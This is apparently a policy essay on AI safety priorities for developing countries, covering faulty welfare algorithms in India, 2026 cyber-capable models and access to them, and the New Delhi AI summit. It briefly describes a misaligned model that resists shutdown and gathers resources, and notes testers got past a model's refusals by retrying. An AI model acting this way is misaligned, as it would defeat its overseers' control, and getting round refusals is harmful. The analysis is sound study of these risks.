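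Similar failures have happened elsewhere in India. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes how a family database in the northern state of Haryana marked living people as dead and cut off their benefits. Officials in Haryana treated the errors as routine paperwork, and they too withheld the source code on intellectual-property grounds. BOOM reports that since July 2025, health workers in several parts of the country have turned away pregnant women seeking food rations because facial recognition software could not match the women's faces to old identity photographs.

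### Elections, surveillance and data work

Segun and colleagues also worry about synthetic media in elections. Besides the ChatGPT comments on Ghana's election, which OpenAI disclosed in February 2025, they report that AI-altered audio clips spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. They also report that people use fake images to shame and intimidate women in politics and journalism. These examples show that people have tried to manipulate voters, but not how many votes changed. The harm to a woman who leaves politics because of a fake sexual image is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on the election result.

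Their evidence on fraud is similar. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, and the local press reported in February 2025 that criminals were using AI to increase their attacks. The total works out to about nine million threats a day, so most were probably automated attempts that failed. It also doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much AI adds to cybercrime in Kenya, though it is good evidence that Kenyans face a lot of attempts.

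The main worry about surveillance is that a system built for one purpose will be used for another. Samagra Vedika began as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest, and the state extended it to food rations the same year. The chief minister's 2026 plan would combine welfare records with health profiles and data from a survey of people's caste, jobs and politics. He also asked officials to consider profiling the government's contract workers, according to The New Indian Express' *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy directs officials to roll out 'unified welfare card'*.

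Officials revising Telangana's electoral rolls already accept a certificate based on ration-card data as proof of eligibility. Telangana Today's *Telangana HC takes up plea on Family Register Certificate* (2026) reports that petitioners have challenged this in the High Court. If the court allows it, a family that wrongly lost its ration card could also find it harder to prove its right to vote. This is not evidence that the state uses the records against its opponents, but a future government could use them that way.

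Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and read disturbing text so that developers can train and filter their models. Contractors hire people for this work in Kenya and other countries. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of campaign groups, called the labour behind AI models "devalued" and "dehumanising" and asked the UN dialogue to end "corporate impunity". The statement includes no figures for wages, hours or injuries, so it is better evidence of the campaigners' demands than of data workers' conditions.

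Governments also create data work. In Tamil Nadu, women who look after small children and new mothers for the state are now overburdened with updating official apps, according to Rebelo. Neither they nor the people who label data for AI companies fit easily under deployment risk. The labellers do their work before a model's release, and a model could be safe for every user even if the people who trained it worked in terrible conditions. Campaigners who include data work in AI safety are in effect asking for it to protect workers as well as users.

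### Whether these harms belong to AI safety

Samagra Vedika is a record-matching system, and no frontier developer built it. A sceptic could reasonably say that Telangana needed better administrative law. If the state had been required to give notice and a hearing before cancelling a card, Bee could have explained her husband's job before she lost her rice, whatever software the officials used. Labour inspectors can deal with bad working conditions, and electoral commissions and police can deal with fake recordings and fraud, without knowing whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

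The sceptic is mostly right about the remedy. But a welfare tribunal that hears one family at a time will struggle to spot a fault that affects thousands, and in Telangana and Haryana no outsider could examine the code. Someone with technical skill has to be able to test such a system before the state relies on it. Orembo would add that ordinary regulators are weakest in the countries she is writing about, so they may not be able to solve the problem on their own.

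An AI safety institute would not automatically do better. Existing institutes get access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, as Orembo notes, and Posidex did not want to cooperate. A new institute in a country with weak regulators could easily be weak too. It would need the government to give it a legal right to inspect software that the government itself uses.

Another worry is that the term "AI safety" will become too broad to be useful. Segun and colleagues use it for threats to humanity and the environment, from election interference to job losses. If job losses count as a safety issue, a minister could call a new coding school a safety programme and claim to have met an international commitment. Testers who study cyberattacks and lawyers who handle welfare appeals also need different skills, and putting their work under one heading doesn't help either group.

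Supporters of the wider meaning reply that the label determines who gets resources. Silva argues that frontier developers' safety frameworks determine which tests people build, and that these tests influence which research gets funded. A few companies already include everyday harms in their frameworks. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a review by an ethics committee, and the AI company Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. These examples suggest that a framework can include such harms without becoming meaningless, as long as it names each one and specifies what should happen when a test finds it. Writing such rules is more useful than arguing over the word, and a government could write them for software it buys.

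The hardest objection to answer is that AI might cause human extinction. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humans are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said that year that he considered digital intelligence replacing people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. If they are right about the stakes, even a small chance of such an outcome could outweigh the harm done when a great many people lose their ration cards. Developing countries that concentrate on harms from deployed systems would also leave decisions about this danger to the governments and companies that already make them.

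Orembo's argument seems to be about which groups can do which safety work, and she doesn't ask anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk. British and American institutes can already test a new model for dangerous abilities, but they are unlikely to notice that a welfare office in Hyderabad has confused two men with similar names. Local researchers and charities can notice such mistakes, and their evidence is useful even if the worst predictions about AI turn out to be wrong.

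That reply is strongest for a country that has little influence over frontier models and many automated decisions to check. It is weaker for India, which has a large market, an AI safety institute and enough specialists to do some of both. A ministry with only two or three people who understand AI has to choose. Orembo gives it good reasons to begin with systems already in use, but no way to decide how much time to spend on an unlikely disaster.

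## The case for treating advanced AI as a danger to developing countries too

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that governments of developing countries should worry about the most advanced AI systems before anyone has finished building them. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

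By "highly capable AI", Abungu and colleagues mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect the leading models to reach that level in five to ten years, which would be between 2029 and 2034. These systems would also need little supervision. Given a goal that takes months, one could compare plans, choose one and revise it if circumstances changed. Abungu and colleagues accept that existing models could already cause some version of the harms they describe.

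### Six routes to harm

The paper's main claim is that advanced AI would do the most damage in countries that are already vulnerable. Many developing countries have weak state institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. Their people also tend to trust technology more, and their cultures have less influence abroad.

Advanced AI could hurt developing countries economically by replacing the cheap labour they sell to the rest of the world through factories, call centres and IT firms. Suppose a British bank pays a company in Manila to answer its customers' calls. If software can answer them for less, the bank may end the contract, and the Philippines would lose export income as well as jobs. Abungu and colleagues expect such office work to be automated first, and manual work to follow as robots improve. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they would get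 more of the gains because they have more of the AI companies, infrastructure and skilled workers.

AI could also make wars more likely and more destructive. A government that fights with autonomous drones loses fewer soldiers, so its leaders risk less politically by going to war. Sceptics say that armed groups in poor countries lack the expertise and computing power for such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers often arm these groups, and cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates armed the warring sides in Sudan. This is a good reply, since groups that receive finished drones don't need the computing power to develop them.

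The third route is repression. A government that wants to watch its critics has so far needed many loyal officers, some of whom might refuse an order out of conscience. AI agents could track people and block their messages around the clock, and they would be less likely to refuse. In many developing countries, the courts, charities and data protection authorities that might resist are weak, short of money or corrupt.

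The argument about manipulation is weaker because the evidence for it doesn't test whether an AI system can manipulate people in developing countries more easily. Abungu and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. They also say that 66% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide, figures they take from the website of a safari company's foundation. Finally, they cite research that links less education to more belief in false scientific claims.

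They argue that models learn Western values from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. One study they cite found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were far more secular than its predecessor's, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. They doubt that further training on local data would undo this, but give little evidence.

The sixth route is mass death caused by a system that nobody can control. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. Raters make mistakes, so a model can learn a goal that differs from the one its developers intended. A very capable system with such a goal might resist being switched off and gather resources for itself. In the worst case, it could cause human extinction.

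AI would contribute to war and repression through the actions of local governments and armed groups, so even a model that always follows instructions could cause these harms. Loss of control over AI doesn't depend on local weaknesses, and it would threaten rich countries as much as developing ones. The paper's evidence about weak institutions therefore supports its claims about repression much better than its claims about extinction.

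Abungu and colleagues say little about hospitals, computer security or public budgets, but weaknesses there would make several of these harms worse. A country with few laboratories would be slower to notice a new disease, and a ministry with old software is easier to hack. A government deep in debt has less money to repair the damage.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

The paper gives cyberattacks only a few sentences, in its discussion of war, but they are now the route to harm with the most evidence. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided not to release it publicly. Graham Lee, who runs the South African bank Capitec, said in TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* that banks used to have months, then weeks, to fix a newly discovered flaw, and that this time was shrinking.

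The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May that developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defences", according to Republic World's *IMF Warns AI-Driven Cyber Threats Could Destabilise Global Financial Markets*. Exame's *A IA que encontra falhas e invade sistemas em minutos acende alerta* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the AI model Mythos particularly effective against systems that were old, badly configured or missing recent updates. AISI did not have enough evidence to judge how Mythos would perform against modern, well-protected systems.

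Recent attacks show that the weaknesses are real, but they don't show that AI was responsible. Intruders spent three weeks in the internal administrative systems of South Africa's Standard Bank, and 1.2 terabytes of data, including identity and card numbers, became public. In *The code that hacks itself*, Mafinyani (2026) sees this as a warning of what an AI attacker could do, but notes that the intruders used familiar methods. Brazil's financial system had 68 cyber incidents by late September 2026, including 49 frauds, compared with 39 frauds in all of 2025 (Shinohara, 2026, *Incidentes cibernéticos batem recorde no sistema financeiro, e BC prepara medidas*). These totals don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

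Anthropic's records are better evidence of AI's role. In September 2026 the company reported that people had used its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and online influence campaigns. The cases involved Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). So misuse of frontier models already reaches some of the world's poorest countries, although we can't tell from a list of cases how much damage it does.

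In 2022, a single ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost at about 2.4% of the country's annual output. Costa Rica was still a middle-income country then, and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

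Customers in poor countries may also have less protection when a bank fails. Australia insures the first A$250,000 of a customer's deposits, and its regulator ensures that banks refund many victims of fraud, as iAfrica's *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks* describes. In a country without such a scheme, a family could lose its savings.

### How much time a restricted model buys

Keeping a model like Mythos away from the public helps only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that might take by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer.

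AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

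The open-weight models were also cheaper. One full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly mattered, because DeepSeek's model refused tasks only occasionally and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are a better guide to attacks on poorly guarded networks than on well-defended ones.

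If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills starting sometime between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos was one of the largest jumps it had seen. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports this caution. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was the best open-weight model at hacking but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

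*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that restricting Mythos had little point because freely available models were catching up. The Kimi result suggests that the restriction still gains some time, though it is not foolproof. According to iAfrica, Anthropic was already investigating a report in April that a small group had used Mythos without permission.

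### Who gets the defensive tools

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. The first group had about 40 members, including large American technology companies and banks. When iAfrica published its report in April, no bank in Australia or Europe had access, so at first some rich countries had to wait too. British banks got access at the end of that month, according to Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*.

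Companies in developing countries soon asked to join. Capitec applied in April and was in talks with Anthropic, but most of South Africa's big banks were still outside the programme, according to TechCentral. Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos* reports that the Indian payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns Paytm, made similar requests.

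India's national payments body, along with a few banks, also wanted early access to Mythos. An unnamed source in NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos* doubted it would succeed, because the model ran on tightly controlled servers in the US and tests on data held abroad would be difficult. India's own rules may have been part of the obstacle, because its central bank has required payment companies to keep their transaction data in India since 2018.

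In June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that four Indian government bodies were understood to have access, including the national computer emergency response team and the agency that protects critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. If the report is right, India's agencies waited about two months longer than the first American companies. The Indian government had also been talking directly to Anthropic's senior leadership, which is help that a smaller country might not get.

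A bank outside the programme still has some protection. Many of the new members maintain software that other organisations use, so a repair made in California can protect a bank in Kampala if the bank installs it. But a bank outside the programme can't use Mythos to search for flaws in software it wrote itself.

Late warnings are a further problem. The Australian government did not receive a report of a June 2026 incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, until September. Australia is a rich country, but it hosts no frontier developer. One case can't establish how long such reports usually take, but a poorer government with fewer security staff would probably find it harder to discover an incident on its own during those months. With an open-weight model, there may be no developer able to send a warning.

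### Biological weapons and lost jobs

Abungu and colleagues fear that AI could guide someone without expertise through designing, building and testing a biological weapon. They rely on policy papers and forecasts, and cite no experiment in which novices tried laboratory work with an AI model's help. OpenAI added the safeguards on ChatGPT agent as a precaution, so those are not strong evidence either. A model that answers written questions well may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

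The argument that poorer countries are exposed to an outbreak is stronger than the evidence that AI will cause one. A disease released in a rich country could spread to places with fewer hospital beds and slower access to vaccines. A natural disease could spread the same way, so better laboratories and disease monitoring would be worth having even if AI never helps anyone make a biological weapon.

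The data on harm through the labour market are better, and so far they show little effect. Georgieva (2026), who heads the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that there is "no apparent impact on the job market". She puts the share of jobs exposed to AI, meaning those it could affect, at about 40% worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, so the share elsewhere is lower on average. Workers in exposed jobs may keep them and become more productive. However, IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand had fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations, while demand grew for workers who can use AI.

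These figures don't answer the question, because Abungu and colleagues are mainly worried about exports. A country could have few exposed jobs overall and still suffer if those jobs bring in much of its foreign income. It would be more useful to know whether foreign companies are cancelling contracts with call centres and IT firms in India, Kenya or the Philippines, and whether they are using software instead.

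Georgieva adds a fiscal danger that the paper leaves out. AI could reduce income from work, and therefore tax revenue, just when governments need more money for training and for people who lose their jobs. Many governments already have high debts. A rich country might be able to support these workers with unemployment insurance, but a poorer one may have to choose between helping them and paying for its schools.

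### Dependence on a few companies

Dependence would be a structural risk even if no model ever helped an attacker. When users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the June 2026 shutdown, some turned to Chinese models. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that the AI startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese open-source models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

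Losing access is therefore a smaller problem for tasks that several models can do. A company that uses a model to help with customer emails can switch to another in a day, but a bank that relies on the best available model to find flaws before attackers do may have no equal substitute. Local servers don't solve this. Anthropic serves Indian customers through Amazon data centres in India, but both companies are American and have to obey US government orders.

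Concentration also creates a financial risk. Georgieva describes how large technology companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from the same companies. These technology companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt, has grown from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She warns that losses could spread around the world if the developers' revenues disappoint. A developing country that uses little AI could still be hurt, for example if frightened investors also sold its government's bonds.

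Iluobe and Selvan are more concerned about political power. They argue that national governments can't deal with concentrated control of AI on their own, and that large technology firms already influence which issues governments prioritize. They also think ordinary harms can make concentration worse. For instance, if disinformation weakens a country's press and parliament, fewer people can stop a company or a president from gaining too much control. This is plausible, but nobody can measure it as directly as AISI measured the lag in hacking skills.

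Avoiding foreign AI would also be risky. Georgieva said in August that the risk of falling behind on AI is "most profound" in developing economies (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026).

### Being exposed and being able to act

Critics call these dangers speculative, which is fair for some of them. The paper's arguments about extinction and manipulation mostly concern what could happen. Its argument about jobs describes a clear mechanism but has little support in the data so far. The cyber danger already exists, since testers have measured what the models can do and Anthropic has documented misuse. A government can take the cyber danger seriously without accepting the rest of the paper.

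Critics also say that a poor country should spend its money on present harms. Iluobe and Selvan discuss a version of this objection, that AI safety is a luxury good countries buy once they have met basic needs. They reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening, and that dependence on foreign technology is growing. This answers a minister who wants to ignore AI safety altogether. It gives less support to Abungu and colleagues' argument, because most of the examples are harms that Orembo would also put first. Iluobe and Selvan add that optimistic speeches and corporate influence make safety look like an obstacle to growth. That may explain why governments neglect safety, but it doesn't address their limited budgets.

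Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety spending can pay for itself, and cite the Costa Rican attack as an example of what neglect can cost. But the spending pays for itself only if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs 2.4% of its output, and a security programme would cut that chance to 3%. The programme would save about 0.05% of output a year on average (two percentage points of 2.4%), so it would be worth funding at 0.01% of output a year but not at 0.1%. Basic measures such as installing updates and keeping backups are probably worth their cost, since they also protect against ordinary criminals.

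A third objection is that poor countries can't do anything about advanced AI. Abungu and colleagues agree that governments can do little at home. People can reach a blocked model through a virtual private network, which hides their location, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. When Abungu and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no regulator in a developing country that had investigated how AI was being used there. They conclude that these countries should set up expert groups on highly capable AI, write its risks into national policy and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments.

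That conclusion depends on two claims, that developing countries are exposed to advanced AI and that they can influence how others build it. The paper is mostly about exposure and largely assumes influence, although it also says that these countries have little bargaining power. A country can be badly exposed to a danger and have no way to reduce it, in which case even good reports from a study group would change nothing. Whether a coalition would do better depends on what its members could offer or withhold.

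But governments can do more at home against cyberattacks than the paper suggests, including steps that don't need a frontier developer's permission. For example, *Brazil May Cut Off Pix Access for Cyber-Weak Banks* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Brazil's central bank is considering limits on access to Pix, the country's instant payment system, for institutions with weak cyber defences. This would give banks a strong reason to improve. India's finance minister told banks in April to prepare a joint response to AI-assisted attacks, and the central bank has since sent them advisories, according to *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI* (Free Press Journal).

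Governments can respond to job losses by paying for training and unemployment support, as far as their debts allow. Loss of control over AI is much harder for them to address, because no law passed in Malawi would change how a company in California trains its models. Malawi's government would have to persuade the company, or a government with power over it.

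## The case for putting access and development first, and India's 2026 summit

The most common view among the governments of developing countries is probably that missing out on AI's benefits is the greatest danger to a poor country. A health minister in Malawi, for example, might complain that her clinics have hardly any AI. Iluobe and Selvan gave every African strategy they rated the top mark for development, and the Group of 77 called AI a development issue before anything else. People who hold this view can accept that AI causes all the harms described so far and still think that going without it would cause more harm.

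### The cost of waiting

Suppose a district hospital can take chest X-rays but has no radiologist, so it sends the images to the capital and waits two weeks for an answer. Software that flags likely tuberculosis the same day would let nurses start treatment sooner, and fewer relatives would catch the disease. A hospital in London would gain much less from the same software because it already employs radiologists. A government could therefore reasonably let the district hospital use software that makes too many mistakes for London, as long as patients do better with it than with a two-week wait. The same reasoning applies to a farmer who never sees an agricultural adviser and to a child in a class of 80. The weakness in this argument is that a hospital without a radiologist also has nobody to notice when the software is wrong.

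Useful tools exist. In February 2026 India's government published 170 examples of AI in use in fields such as health, farming and education, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the New Delhi summit by the consultancy The Asia Group. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe Adalat AI, a tool used by Indian courts and now in trials in Africa. They expect it to transfer well because it needs few resources and the countries share a common-law tradition. But people who compile such examples choose successes, so the collections can't show how often AI projects fail. Singh and her colleagues suggest documenting failures too.

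Tight budgets strengthen the argument. Suppose a government can afford a testing laboratory or cheap computing power for local companies, but not both. The laboratory might find that an American model helps with cyberattacks, which British or American testers would probably have found anyway. The computing power might produce a farming app in a language that no American company serves. So a poor country has some reason to let richer ones pay for tests of model risk and to spend its own money on access. This reasoning doesn't apply to deployment risk, because no foreign institute is likely to check how a welfare office in Lilongwe treats its applicants.

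### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Many supporters of this view also fear that safety rules will protect the companies that are already ahead. If a law required a $200,000 audit of every AI product, a company with annual sales of $20 billion would barely notice, but a start-up in Nairobi with annual sales of $400,000 would have to spend half of them on one audit and might give up. Singh and colleagues do not want governance to "entrench the existing concentration of technological capability". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a similar fear in much of the world that economic and regulatory barriers will shut countries out.

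How justified the fear is depends on the rule. It is much more justified for an audit of every product than for the developers' thresholds for biological weapons or automated AI research, which a start-up adapting an existing model for farmers would not come close to reaching. Limits on open-weight models would be more serious, because a small company can build on such a model without anyone's permission. Developers may also withhold their best models for safety reasons, as Indian payment companies found when they asked for Mythos.

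### How India framed the summit

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the largest diplomatic forum for this view so far. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in India's IT ministry, said that people should judge the summit "by the lives it improves" and not by how many declarations it produced, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. The programme had three themes, "people, planet and progress", and seven working groups. One group dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the other six covered skills, inclusion, science, energy and resilience, access to computing power and data, and economic growth.

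India also opened its summit to the public, whereas the Bletchley Park summit was closed. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, The Asia Group at more than 500,000 and Singh and colleagues at about 600,000. More than 300 exhibitors took part. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI presented two language models, the larger of which works in 22 Indian languages. Casovan (2026) writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that language came up in almost every session she attended, because companies cannot spread AI widely if it works well only in English. She also heard more about international cooperation and shared tools than she had expected.

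### What the declaration contains

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is short and follows the seven working groups. The signatories write in the first sentence that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Most of the rest is about getting AI to more people through cheaper AI resources, internet connections, training and open-source applications.

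In a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories describe secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust" and support "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and advice. This seems to be the project the safety working group had proposed as the "AI Safety Commons", according to Singh and colleagues.

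The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and six in Paris's. Word counts are a crude measure, since governments can write "safety" often and promise nothing, but the New Delhi text also lacks substance on safety. The signatories name only one problem that AI might cause, its growing demand for energy and natural resources. They mention neither deployment risks, such as wrongly cancelled ration cards, nor model risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

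Published counts of the signatories differ because countries kept joining. On 21 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 signatories (86 countries and two organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia was probably the last to join.

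The signatories include the United States, China, Russia and every member of the G7 group of rich democracies, but only 12 African countries. Kenya, Ethiopia and Egypt signed. South Africa and Nigeria did not, and neither did the African Union, whose Commission had endorsed the Paris statement a year earlier. Pakistan did not sign either. A government may be absent for reasons unrelated to the text, but the list doesn't support a claim that India spoke for developing countries as a whole.

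Britain and the United States both signed in New Delhi after refusing to sign in Paris. The voluntary wording probably helped persuade the US. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but Brookings reads the American signature as a sign that the US may still accept loose cooperation. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain had complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security, and the New Delhi text has even less on both.

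### What the companies promised

On 19 February, 13 AI developers signed a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contains two voluntary promises. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

The companies agreed to study how people use their systems and to publish anonymous totals, so that governments can see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group, they should do this before the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. A labour ministry might learn, for example, that most people in its country use chatbots to write software, and plan its training courses accordingly.

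They also promised better evaluations for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. Companies and governments are supposed to develop datasets and benchmarks together. But companies keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and evaluation methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A developer could therefore test a model in Hindi and Swahili with questions translated from English and claim to have kept its promise.

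Neither promise obliges a company to reach a certain score or to hold back a model that does badly. The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 were also voluntary, but they asked each company to define risks it would consider intolerable. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who work for civil-society groups and universities, still call the language commitment a massive step forward in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They worry that it could become a "box-checking exercise", and want companies to publish detailed results and let independent researchers run their own tests.

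By early October 2026 the clearest follow-up had come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published in July, cites the New Delhi commitments. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It argues that attackers don't all write in English, and that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. So the industry applied India's concern about languages to the dangers that developers already put first. That is useful, but the guide does not show that any company follows its practices.

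The Asia Group also reports that Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Companies' usage figures aren't due until the Geneva summit.

### The investment

The summit did more for investment than for rules. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports Vaishnaw's forecast that India would receive more than $200 billion for AI and advanced technology over the next two years. The largest pledges run for much longer, with Reliance Industries promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani Group $100 billion by 2035. At a steady rate of spending, the two companies would invest a little over $50 billion in the first two years.

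Most of this money is for data centres in India, so it does little for Malawi. Even within India, a data centre doesn't put software in a village clinic, and it may mostly serve customers elsewhere. Singh and colleagues expect data centres' share of India's electricity use to rise from under 1% to about 3% by 2030. Many data centres are in cities already short of water, and Indian law doesn't require a full environmental assessment before a company builds one.

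Supporters of faster access also disagree about whose technology to use. Kratsios told the summit that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant American technology with local products built on top. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, warned that every government and hospital needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button". Four months later, the US order that shut down Fable 5 illustrated the risk he described. The quickest route to access may therefore add to structural risk, but a country that builds more of its own technology will usually wait longer for it.

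### Two readings of New Delhi

Singh and colleagues think India showed that frontier developers do not have to define the global conversation about AI. Their institution, Carnegie India, advised one of the working groups, so they are not neutral, but their point about agenda-setting is hard to dispute. India got rival powers to sign a text about skills, affordable access to AI and the use of AI for development. It also persuaded the leading American developers to promise better tests in neglected languages and figures on how people use their systems.

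Critics think safety lost ground at the summit. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", according to the newsletter *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Brookings found it more like a trade show than a policy conference, though its staff also heard serious discussions about testing. Yoshua Bengio also presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* there.

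Both readings are largely right, but India deserves only part of the blame for the decline of safety. The decline began in Paris, and Britain and the US have since taken "safety" out of their institutes' names. If India had insisted on a strong passage about catastrophic risk, it might well have lost the American signature. But it could have asked for more on everyday harms, and a host that wanted to put developing countries' concerns first had good reason to.

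The summit succeeded in setting the agenda but did less to produce evidence that outsiders rely on. The Trusted AI Commons and the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful AI projects, could help, but Singh and colleagues warn that the Impact Commons will become unreliable without steady funding and staff to keep it up to date. Fifteen research institutions also started a network for trustworthy AI in developing countries, which may produce tests that others use.

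It is too early to say whether India changed the behaviour of developers. India clearly had something to offer them, since Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru around the time of the summit and OpenAI agreed to rent space in an Indian data centre. But the companies agreed to publish data and improve their own tests, which are fairly easy promises to keep. Prasada's standard, the number of lives improved, is even harder to apply, because the declaration contains no targets.

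### The reply that safety helps development

*AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) calls the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy". It argues that people will use AI only if they trust it, and will trust it only if it has safeguards suited to where they live. It adds that laws, trained staff and a public body for AI safety would help a country build an AI industry that lasts. The paper is a two-page abstract without data of its own, but Wiaterek and Perlo give examples in their Brookings article with Sumaya Nur Adan.

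The main example for trust is M-PESA, a service that lets Kenyans send money by mobile phone. Wiaterek and colleagues credit its success to strong security and the institutions behind it. These probably mattered, since few people would put their wages into a system that loses money. But one success can't show how much they mattered compared with low prices or the large number of shops that handled cash for the service. Kenya's regulators let the service start in 2007, several years before they wrote detailed rules for mobile payments, so the example could also be used to argue for adopting AI first and regulating it later.

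A bigger problem is that Wiaterek and colleagues say public trust in AI is already high in these countries because people see its benefits. If so, lack of trust isn't holding adoption back, and more safeguards may not increase adoption. Testing could even reduce trust, for instance by showing that a popular chatbot gives bad medical advice. That would be a good outcome, but it would not speed up adoption. The better argument for safeguards is that people who trust a system are less likely to check it, so its failures do more harm. A scandal over one system might also put people off others that work well. Researchers could test this by comparing use of similar services in districts where a system has failed publicly and districts where it has not.

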